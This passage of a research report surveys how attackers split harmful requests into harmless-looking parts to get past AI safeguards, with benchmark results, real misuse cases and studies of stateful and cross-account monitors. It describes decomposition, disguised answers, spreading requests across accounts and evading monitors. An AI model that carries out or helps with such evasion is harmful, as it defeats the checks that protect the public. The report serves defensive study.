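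A provider checking a single image could not tell whether the person in it had consented. It would have to ask for proof of consent or block sexualised images of every identifiable person, including adults who had agreed to them. Sexual images of children need no exception for consent, so the case for removing the capability altogether is strongest for those images.

The commentary suggests that regulators might extend the same approach to code that can be used as malware and to instructions for making dangerous substances. It rejects dual use as a defence when the harm is severe and foreseeable, and when proportionate controls could reduce it. That is a good reason to require some control, but it does not show which control is proportionate. Defenders of computer systems need some of the same code as attackers, so a model that could not write it would be of little use to them.

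### What an answer can and cannot reveal

With safe completion, motive can be largely irrelevant, as it was to the Supreme Court in *Gregory*. Honest users and attackers who send the same dual-use prompt can all get a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, though honest users who need those details still go without them.

Rewording only the question is less effective against an output rule, so attackers may disguise the answer as well, which lowers its quality. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

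An output check can act only after the model has produced something to check. In Anthropic's 2025 test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a complete success. In some high-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI reduces the risk of acting too late by pausing the answer as soon as a fast classifier flags it. A slower check then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

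Pausing is less useful when a model can act as well as write. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go beyond the user's instructions, but the monitor runs while Astra works, and the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

Both companies accept that some forbidden answers will get through, because they expect a serious attacker to need many of them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a multi-step process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers throughout a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

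That calculation assumes that each step requires an answer the classifier is meant to block. If every step looks harmless, a perfect output rule will allow all ten. OpenAI's threat assessment for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

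## How splitting a task defeats rules on single exchanges

A classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together would still allow the payroll chatbot's two totals. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakness would remain even if nobody could trick a model into giving a forbidden answer.

### Forcing an answer and inferring one

They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An example is an employee who rewords "What is Dana's salary?" until the chatbot gives the figure. Some of these attacks hide the request in fragments, but the model must still write out the forbidden answer, so an output filter can catch it.

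An *inferential adversary* wants to learn something and does not need the model to state it. The employee who subtracts one total from another is an example. This attacker's success is a matter of degree, because a permitted answer can improve a guess slightly or settle the question completely.

Glukhov and colleagues measure that success as *impermissible information leakage* (IIL). It compares the probability the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after questioning the model:

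$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose an attacker faces a multiple-choice question with four options and has no idea which is right, so *p*<sub>before</sub> is 0.25. After asking some permitted questions, the attacker is 90% sure of the correct option. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If the answers had left the probability at 0.25, the ratio would be 1 and the leakage zero.

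Multiplying by *p*<sub>after</sub> keeps the score low when the attacker's final confidence is low. An attacker who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% and one who goes from 10% to 90% have both become nine times as confident. The first still knows almost nothing and scores about 0.02, while the second scores about 1.98.

The researchers tested the idea on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions about hazardous subjects, all of which a safety filter flagged when asked directly. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs. When a small model from Mistral carried out the attack, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 per biology question, compared with 0.43 for an automated method that repeatedly reworded the question. A leakage of 0.95 is roughly equivalent to an attacker going from 25% to 81%. The filters flagged the decomposition attack 0.34 times per biology question and the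 rewording attack 1.15 times. In chemistry, the same attacking model leaked 0.48 with decomposition and 0.32 with rewording, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a limit on leakage costs honest users

If leakage is the harm, a provider could set a limit on it. Suppose no single answer may leak more than ε on average, whatever the attacker asks and already believes. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on the total leakage from *k* answers:

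$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + D$$

The term *D* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the forbidden fact is fixed. If they are independent in that sense, *D* is zero and the leaks add up, so ten answers limited to 0.05 each can leak at most 0.5 in total.

The payroll example shows that a limit on single answers gives little protection when *D* is large. Each total alone leaks almost nothing about Dana's pay and would satisfy a strict limit, but the two together reveal it exactly. If the employee had thought four salaries equally likely, the leakage would rise from nearly zero for either total to log 4, or about 1.39, for both.

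Even where the limit works, it makes the service less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to enforce the limit, in which the system returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty response otherwise. The system sets *t* to ε divided by the leakage of the worst possible answer, or to 1 if that answer is already within the limit. Suppose the worst answer would leak 0.5, and the provider wants to keep the total at 0.5 over ten questions with *D* at zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05, so *t* is 0.1 and the user gets a real answer one time in ten. An honest user who asks the same questions loses 90% of the value of the service.

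A better-designed system might waste less, so they also prove an upper bound for any system that meets the limit. An honest user can learn at most the sum of ε and two other amounts from an answer. The first is the part of the user's question that would remain unanswered even if the forbidden question were answered. The second is how much the answer raises an attacker's confidence in a harmless conclusion. Someone asking about medieval poetry loses little under this bound, because knowing how to make a weapon would not answer the question. A vaccine researcher who needs the same facts as an attacker can learn hardly more than the attacker is allowed to.

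The theorem proves that the conflict exists but doesn't show how large it is for a real chatbot. To calculate ε, a provider would need to know what every possible attacker already believes and how much every possible question would reveal. The proof assumes that the safeguard cannot see earlier exchanges, but Sun and colleagues find a similar conflict for monitors that keep a history. If attackers and honest users ask for the same things through accounts that look equally new, the service has to treat them alike, so stronger protection means blocking more honest users.

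Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to one in privacy research. Organisations once tried to anonymise datasets by deleting names, but researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. One response was *differential privacy*, which adds controlled random noise so that no individual's data has much effect on a published result.

Adding noise would help the payroll company. If the chatbot shifted each total at random by up to $20,000, the subtraction could put Dana's salary anywhere from $50,000 to $130,000, while a manager's $800,000 budget would be off by at most 2.5%. The chatbot would have to use the same shift whenever someone repeated a question, or the employee could average out the noise. It is much harder to see an equivalent for an explanation of a laboratory method, where a small random error could make the answer useless to everyone.

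### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

The questions in the 2024 experiment came from a well-known test of hazardous knowledge, and most models will answer that test's questions when asked directly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. An attacker gains nothing by splitting a question that a model would answer anyway, and splitting lowered accuracy in the paper's tests.

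They therefore looked for questions on which an attacker would really need a strong model and could not get a direct answer from it. They call the advantage it gives the attacker *misuse uplift*:

$$\text{misuse uplift} = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the help of a strong, guarded model, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes alone. If the weak model can do 80% of the tasks alone and the attack raises that to 85%, the strong model has added 5 percentage points of uplift.

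To build the test, which they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions into more dangerous ones. Three filters then reduced the 4,800 candidates:

1. Three capable models that were willing to answer had to agree on the correct option, which left 4,042 questions.
2. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
3. Two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts, which left 50 biology questions.

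An appendix to the paper gives a different starting count, 7,500 candidates generated over three rounds, but the same 50 questions at the end. The researchers also produced 15 questions on cybersecurity.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a newer benchmark for AI agents, has similar entry requirements. Each task must be harmful but divisible into parts that are harmless on their own, and a weak model without safeguards must be unable to do the whole task directly. Because each part is harmless on its own, any accurate rule on single requests will allow it.

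### How often each kind of attack succeeded

Brown and colleagues compared two versions of decomposition, an existing one and an improved one, with four other automated attacks. The other attacks reworded the question or tried to persuade the model to answer. Every attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

| Model | Direct question | Best of the four other attacks | Better version of decomposition |
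|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

The figures are the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The gap between decomposition and the other attacks was largest on GPT-5, the best guarded of the seven models. The two versions of decomposition reached 45.3% and 50.6%, while three of the four other attacks reached 13% to 19% and the fourth did no better than asking directly. On four of the other models, the best rewording or persuasion attack did about as well as decomposition or better. So when a model resists rewording better, decomposition becomes relatively more attractive to an attacker.

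GPT-5 responded to 48.3% of the parts in the decomposition attack, compared with about 1% of the original questions. Its training still enabled it to detect something wrong in many of the parts. Someone who divided the task more skilfully might do better than these automated methods.

### Guessing, sample size and the answer key

The table makes decomposition look more effective than it was. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% on direct questions because refusals count as wrong answers. In a decomposition attack, the weak model always chooses an option, so it can guess correctly even when GPT-5 refuses to help.

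If an attacker learns the answers to some questions and guesses the rest, a score of 50.6% means learning about 34% of them. Guessing can also raise the scores of the other attacks. If GPT-5 refused every question that the best of them failed to get right, guessing on those questions would raise that attack's score from 18.7% to about 39%, and the advantage of decomposition would shrink from 32 points to about 12. This is the most generous assumption for rewording, because some failures may have been wrong answers instead of refusals. The real advantage therefore lies somewhere between 12 and 32 points.

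The uplift is also smaller than the raw score of 50.6%. In a separate test, the weak model scored between 28% and 33% when it had to divide and answer the questions alone, so the uplift is roughly 17 to 23 points.

The paper gives a margin of about 2 points for most scores, but that cannot include the uncertainty from having only 50 questions. If those questions are a sample of the dangerous questions someone might ask, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. The gap between decomposition and the best alternative is too large to dismiss on GPT-5, but on most other models it could be due to which questions happened to pass the filters.

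The answer key is another weakness, because no human expert decided which options were right. The researchers treated the answer three models agreed on as correct, but models can share a mistake, and one of the three, GPT-4.1, had also written the questions. The third filter makes this worse because it keeps questions on which weaker models disagree with the key, and an error in the key would cause such disagreement. However, across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on the 50 questions closely followed scores on established biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which would be unlikely if much of the key were wrong.

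Uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues repeated the GPT-5 test with stronger open models, whose safeguards an attacker can remove. Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3 235B scored 73% with or without it. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it had refused many of the questions when asked directly. Uplift was generally smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them.

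As open models improve, an attacker has less reason to split a task to get help from a guarded one. Brown and colleagues reply that a hosted model can still help by running faster or having better tools, which matters more for long projects than for multiple-choice questions. All seven guarded models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the same attacks would succeed now.

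### Detecting the parts one prompt at a time

Brown and colleagues tested whether a provider could train a classifier to recognise the parts of a split task. They took questions that guarded models refuse and similar questions that those models answer, and split both sets in the same way. They then used a classifier to predict which set each resulting prompt came from.

They report the results as AUC, the *area under the curve* that shows how many harmful prompts a classifier catches at each false positive rate. AUC is also the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guessed at random would score 0.5, and one that ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one would score 1.

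| Classifier | Parts of split questions | Reworded or persuasive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B, as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| The same model after training on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The defender had an unusual advantage because the training examples came from the same program that produced the test prompts. Even so, the trained classifier ranked split questions only a little better than the released version had ranked the other attacks.

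An AUC of 0.76 is far too low to be useful when harmful prompts are rare. In one test, one prompt in a hundred was harmful, and the researchers set the classifier to catch 90% of them. Only 1.5% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, barely better than the 1% it would have got by flagging every prompt. These figures imply that it flagged about 60% of the harmless prompts.

Better classifiers can probably improve on Llama Guard, a small model from 2024. But the test labels each prompt by the question it came from, so two identical dual-use prompts could get opposite labels.

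Agents leave more to detect because they act as well as answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a split task typically does some harm, such as taking credentials, several requests before it completes the main harm. A rule on single exchanges can catch that earlier step even if the exchange doesn't reveal the step's purpose.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

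Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known example of splitting outside a laboratory. Attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

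The attackers divided the operation into tasks that looked innocent out of context. They also lied about who they were and what the work was for, so the case does not show how far splitting alone would have got them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

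Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than human hackers could work. A check that read each request separately could not detect that speed.

### 832 banned accounts

In a larger study from June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

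The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their sample also probably leans towards accounts that did more, because they included only banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

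The study counts techniques, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, and does not record whether anyone split a task. Still, it shows why adding up suspicious requests may not be enough. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had built a system that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out largely by itself.

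### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case allows a rare comparison of direct and split requests. An Iranian actor with free accounts across 16 one-person organisations used Claude to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work across later, smaller sessions. The company gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

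Four groups that used Claude to develop weapons software divided their work among many sessions to hide its purpose. One, in northern Yemen, was working on guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but missed others, and the group went on to test-fire a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude why.

In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. The buyer asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says each request seemed "individually mundane". But Claude also helped write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and a rule on single exchanges could in principle have caught those.

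Harm can also be invisible in single exchanges when nobody has split a task. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, while the company told customers that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic says neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange. Campaigns to train rival models on Claude's answers also depend on collecting many exchanges.

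The biology cases differ because even a monitor that sees the whole project may not be able to tell whether it is harmful. One customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the proposed research was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that a classifier in such technical fields cannot allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work, and that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

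### How common splitting is

These publications show that attackers split tasks and that some get useful help by doing so, but they can't show how often. Anthropic chose the 2026 cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, which probably makes elaborate methods look more common than they are. But splitting is meant to avoid detection, so the people who do it best are the least likely to appear among banned accounts, and the cases underrepresent them.

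Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own models. One platform in the biology cases served dozens of researchers and automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Unless the two companies compared records, Anthropic could see only the permitted part of that work and the competitor only the rest.

The closest thing to a systematic search was a sweep of 30 days of activity that Anthropic associated with adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The sweep counted research projects in a group already under suspicion, so it doesn't show how common splitting is. To estimate that, a provider would have to read the full histories of randomly chosen accounts, including ones no safeguard had flagged, and most of those accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

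## Judging requests together, over time and across accounts

The payroll chatbot can catch the subtraction only if it has a record of the first total when someone asks for the second. It could list the people each total covers and refuse any new total whose list differs from an earlier one by a single name. This rule can be exact because totals combine in a known way. Few other requests do, so most stateful monitors use a language model to judge whether a set of requests would together produce something forbidden.

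### What a monitor keeps and when it acts

A provider first has to choose what the monitor can see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the options: the current prompt and answer, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. A longer record can reveal a task that someone has split into separate requests. The paper also gives reasons to use less of this information, including cost, privacy and the inconvenience of identity checks.

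The provider also chooses how often the monitor scores a conversation and what score triggers a block. Suppose a monitor rates a conversation from 1 to 10 after every message, and the provider sets the threshold at 7. If the scores run 2, 4, 5, 7, the fourth message triggers a block. A block can mean refusing one request, ending the conversation or shutting out the user.

### A rolling window and a buffer

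The simplest memory is a *rolling window* of a user's most recent requests. The amount of text the judging model can take in at once limits the window's size, which Brown and colleagues assumed to be about 30 requests in their 2025 benchmark study. A window works well when a large share of a user's requests are suspicious. If only one in a hundred is suspicious, and these are evenly spaced, a window of 30 never contains two of them.

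Brown and colleagues proposed a *buffer* that keeps a user's most suspicious requests rather than the most recent ones. A small classifier scores each request, and the buffer holds the 30 highest-scoring ones from the user's whole history. If four of a user's 400 requests are suspicious, the buffer can hold all four. A language model then reads the buffered requests, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign. If it labels the user harmful, the system denies all of that user's further requests.

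In tests with histories of 10 to 400 requests, the buffer raised the AUC of a large judging model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model trained on these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. These figures compare each model with and without the buffer, so they don't show how much a buffer improves on a rolling window.

Heavy harmless traffic pushes suspicious requests out of a window but affects a buffer less. Even so, when Brown and colleagues set the buffer to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct, whether one request in ten was harmful or one in 4,000. Without the buffer, that share fell from 16% to almost zero as harmful requests became rarer. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the buffer flags users and the other method flags prompts. A provider that banned everyone the buffer flagged would mostly ban innocent people.

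The buffer also works only if the parts of a harmful task look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests. A single-prompt classifier may be accurate enough to choose which requests to keep even if it is too inaccurate to use for blocking. If the parts score no higher than other requests, the buffer fills up with irrelevant ones.

### Reading a conversation in order

A buffer sorted by suspicion loses the order of events. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight *sequential monitor*, which rereads the conversation so far at each step and estimates whether its requests serve a harmful goal. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, they split harmful tasks for AI agents into steps that looked harmless and had people check the results. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless steps made the harmful goal harder to recognise. *TwinGate*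 (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the monitor depends on a stable user identity, because it follows one user through one continuous session.

The unified benchmark, published in October 2026, reuses those tasks and some of the 2025 monitor's prompts. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In some, a user splits a harmful task into parts. In others, the agent receives a harmful instruction through a tool, for example in an email it opens (*prompt injection*). The benchmark measures both whether and when a monitor raises an alarm.

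To judge the timing, the researchers define a *harm window*. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as well timed. One at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

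The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows five of them, all using Google's Gemma 4 26B as the judge. The percentages are the best each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: first flag in harm window | Prompt injection: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the current message, judges the action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
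| Sees the full history, judges the content | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| Sees the full history, judges the action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotes relevant passages, then judges them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |
| Basic prompt from the 2025 sequential monitor | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 |

A monitor can judge content (whether the requests, taken together, have a harmful purpose) or action (whether what the agent is doing now is harmful). The choice makes little difference to the AUC for split tasks, but on prompt injection the content monitors do hardly better than chance. The harmless and harmful transcripts in that test contain the same malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it, so a monitor can only tell them apart by the agent's behaviour.

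The poor timing on split tasks comes almost entirely from monitors flagging too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless on their own. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as on time raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models chose it, and two of them picked exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked.

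For a provider that mainly wants to prevent harm, an early flag is much better than a late one. But an early flag interrupts people who have not yet done anything wrong, and it leaves a reviewer with less evidence. The benchmark includes transcripts that match a harmful one up to the first harmful step, where the agent refuses and so prevents the harm. With most judging models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts.

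There are also reasons to be cautious about the high detection rates. A monitor given only the current message reached an AUC of 0.904, so many of these split tasks could be detected without any history. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and in the main tests no one adapted to the monitor.

### Looking across accounts

All of these monitors work only when the parts of a task appear in one user's record. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

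An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then converts the request and its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and compares it with the average embedding of each cluster. It adds the request to the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. It stores each cluster's suspicious requests in order of score, without duplicates.

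A second model reviews a request if it looks suspicious in its own right or if its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests. Suppose a cluster's four highest scores must add up to more than 2 to trigger a review. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would do so, although none of the four requests would have been refused alone. The second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. Reviews are rare, so about 99% of requests are hardly delayed.

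The researchers spread attacks across many accounts and hid them in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. An ordinary monitor using the same judging model caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

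Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large, which matters because real attackers are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. They also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, though an attacker might still finish the task after one refusal. The false positive rates are high for a commercial service. Even 1.47% is about thirty times the share of live queries that Anthropic's final classifier system flagged, although that system covered different subjects and its figure counts queries rather than conversations.

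Six testers then spent two months looking for weaknesses. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The final version compares each request with several clusters and ranks the evidence. It also helped against ordinary rewording, because people who try many versions of a request leave similar traces in each account they use.

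TwinGate, the system that Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, uses no account information. It stores two embeddings of every past request, one for its literal meaning and one for its likely purpose. The researchers trained the purpose embeddings on thousands of split tasks, so that the parts of one harmful task would lie close together even when they were worded very differently. A request that nearly repeats an earlier one gets the same decision as before. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks it if its purpose closely matches that of any earlier request.

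TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. On a stricter subset of the test, the first block came on average between the second and third request. These figures are much better than the clustering monitor's, but the test was significantly easier because few of the harmless users would have been asking for the same things as the attackers. The harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, while the harmful tasks came from safety benchmarks.

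### A limit that better recognition cannot remove

The August 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which has the same lead author as TwinGate, centers on honest users who ask for the same things. The study considers an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power. The monitor has access to every request, the list of accounts the service can link, and exact information about what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. It lacks only information about who combines the answers.

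Suppose a harmful task needs parts A, B and C, and three unconnected accounts each ask for one of them. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The requests and answers would be the same in both cases, so a monitor must treat them the same way, even if it reads the answers as well as the requests.

The researchers then calculate how much protection the ideal monitor can buy by refusing honest users. Their first result assumes the following:

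- The attacker plans every request in advance and makes one attempt at each part.
- Obtaining all the parts is the only way to complete the task.
- Honest users also ask for each part, and nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs.
- Different parts and different tasks involve separate sets of requests.
- The monitor knows which part of each task the fewest honest users want.

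Under these assumptions, the lowest achievable rate of attack success is:

$$\text{success} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

*B* is the expected number of honest requests the monitor blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block for full protection.

Suppose 10 honest users ask for part A, 25 for part B and 40 for part C. Blocking any one part stops the attack, and refusing everyone who asks for A turns away the fewest honest users, so *D* is 10.

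| Honest requests blocked, on average (*B*) | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0% |

The attacker's request for A looks like the ten honest requests for A. If the monitor refuses it 20% of the time, it must also refuse each honest one 20% of the time, or two on average. If the provider may refuse only 1% of the 75 honest requests, *B* is 0.75 and the attack succeeds 92.5% of the time.

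With several tasks, *D* is the sum across tasks of the fewest honest requests a monitor must refuse to block one part of each task. In the researchers' dataset of 91 tasks, *D* is 1,998 of the 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. By the same formula, a monitor limited to refusing 1% of honest requests could not reduce attack success below about 94%.

### Familiar accounts and repeated attempts

The monitor can refuse fewer honest requests if it can recognise honest users. Suppose all ten honest requests for part A come from one laboratory's long-standing account, while the attacker uses a new one. The monitor can refuse the first request for A from any unfamiliar account and allow the laboratory's later ones. It then refuses the laboratory once instead of ten times, and that refusal becomes a smaller share of the total as the laboratory makes more requests.

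In the dataset, complete protection against one attempt required refusing 17.54% of honest requests when every honest user had a new account, but only about 0.80% when the honest requests for each part came from one stable group. The requests were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from recognising their senders. Most cases between these extremes were much less favourable than the stable groups. When the researchers assigned honest requests to groups at random and allowed 1% of them to be refused, the median attack success was still 80%.

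Repeated attempts remove the advantage because the rule refuses few honest requests only if it refuses each newcomer just once. If it allows second attempts, the attacker's gets through too. If the monitor keeps refusing, honest newcomers who try again are also refused every time, which uses up the provider's 1% limit. In the favourable case with stable groups, the lowest possible attack success rate at that limit rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

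This depends on how the provider counts failures to help honest users. If it counts one failure for each honest user who never gets an answer, however often that user tries, the number of attempts does not affect the limit. That is arguably the fairer measure, because a researcher refused sixteen times has lost only one piece of work.

A real monitor's decisions are also not perfectly consistent, so an attacker who keeps trying is likely to get through eventually, as with rewording. The attacker learns from every decision, while the provider never finds out whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, an attacker who learned only from the monitor's decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

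### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that could be run safely in isolation and checked automatically. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and the attacker's own model could not complete it alone. The tasks needed 365 parts in total, and each of the 11,393 honest requests asked for one of them. The researchers checked that the answers worked.

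The study compared ten policies, including no defence and one policy that knew exactly which part each request would supply. None stopped the attacks while staying within the study's limits of 1% for honest look-alikes and 0.5% for unrelated traffic. The table shows results for one attempt at each of the 21 tasks reserved for the main evaluation. It also includes a perfectly informed monitor for comparison.

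| Policy | Attack success | Honest look-alikes refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted 2025 sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Best match to a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of parts, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
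| Exact knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On 11 families of tasks that the defences had not seen, with many honest requests that resembled attacks, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. Defence was easier with fewer of these honest requests. When there was one for every attack request, two monitors cut first-attempt success to 40% and 65%, but success within five attempts was 84% and 100% respectively.

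The adapted monitors' scores are weak evidence of what a well-resourced provider could achieve. Four of them used a small model, with 2 billion parameters, as the judge and read only the first 400 characters of each request. For nearly all the honest requests, that text ended before the user said what they wanted. TwinGate's designers had tested it on general requests, and here it had to handle long programming requests in a shortened form. Fixing this still produced no setting within the limits.

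The results from the policy with exact knowledge are better evidence because they avoid all these problems. When the policy kept one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the honest requests that resembled attacks. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests, but it stopped no attacks when the attackers used new accounts.

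These results are compatible with the clustering monitor's success. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed attacks with general programming and web tasks, so unusual requests were a useful warning sign. Sun and colleagues mixed attack requests with honest copies of the same requests. The more often honest people need the parts of a harmful task, the more a provider's traffic resembles Sun and colleagues' test. Public data do not show how often honest people need them.

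A provider might also accept refusing a fifth or a quarter of honest look-alikes because they are a small part of its traffic. In one of the simulations, they made up 610 of every million harmless requests. The researchers calculated that using a single record for all accounts would stop every attack and refuse about 155 harmless requests per million, assuming perfect recognition. All of those refusals would still affect people doing legitimate work in sensitive fields, such as security engineers.

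### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when the monitor has only the requests and the account links that the service can already see. Sun and colleagues suggest several ways to get around it, all of which add information or restrict what an attacker can do.

Reliable linkage would show which accounts belong together. The payroll company already has this if every employee must log in, but it still couldn't tell whether two colleagues were sharing answers. Requiring a payment or a waiting period for each new identity would limit how often someone could start over. The payment or wait would have to be large enough to deter an attacker but small enough for an honest newcomer to accept.

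A provider can also control how people use an answer. The payroll chatbot could enter team totals into a budget form that only the finance department can open. Managers would still get their budgets, and the employee would have no figures to subtract. This is harder to do with advice or explanations, which a user can copy anywhere.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

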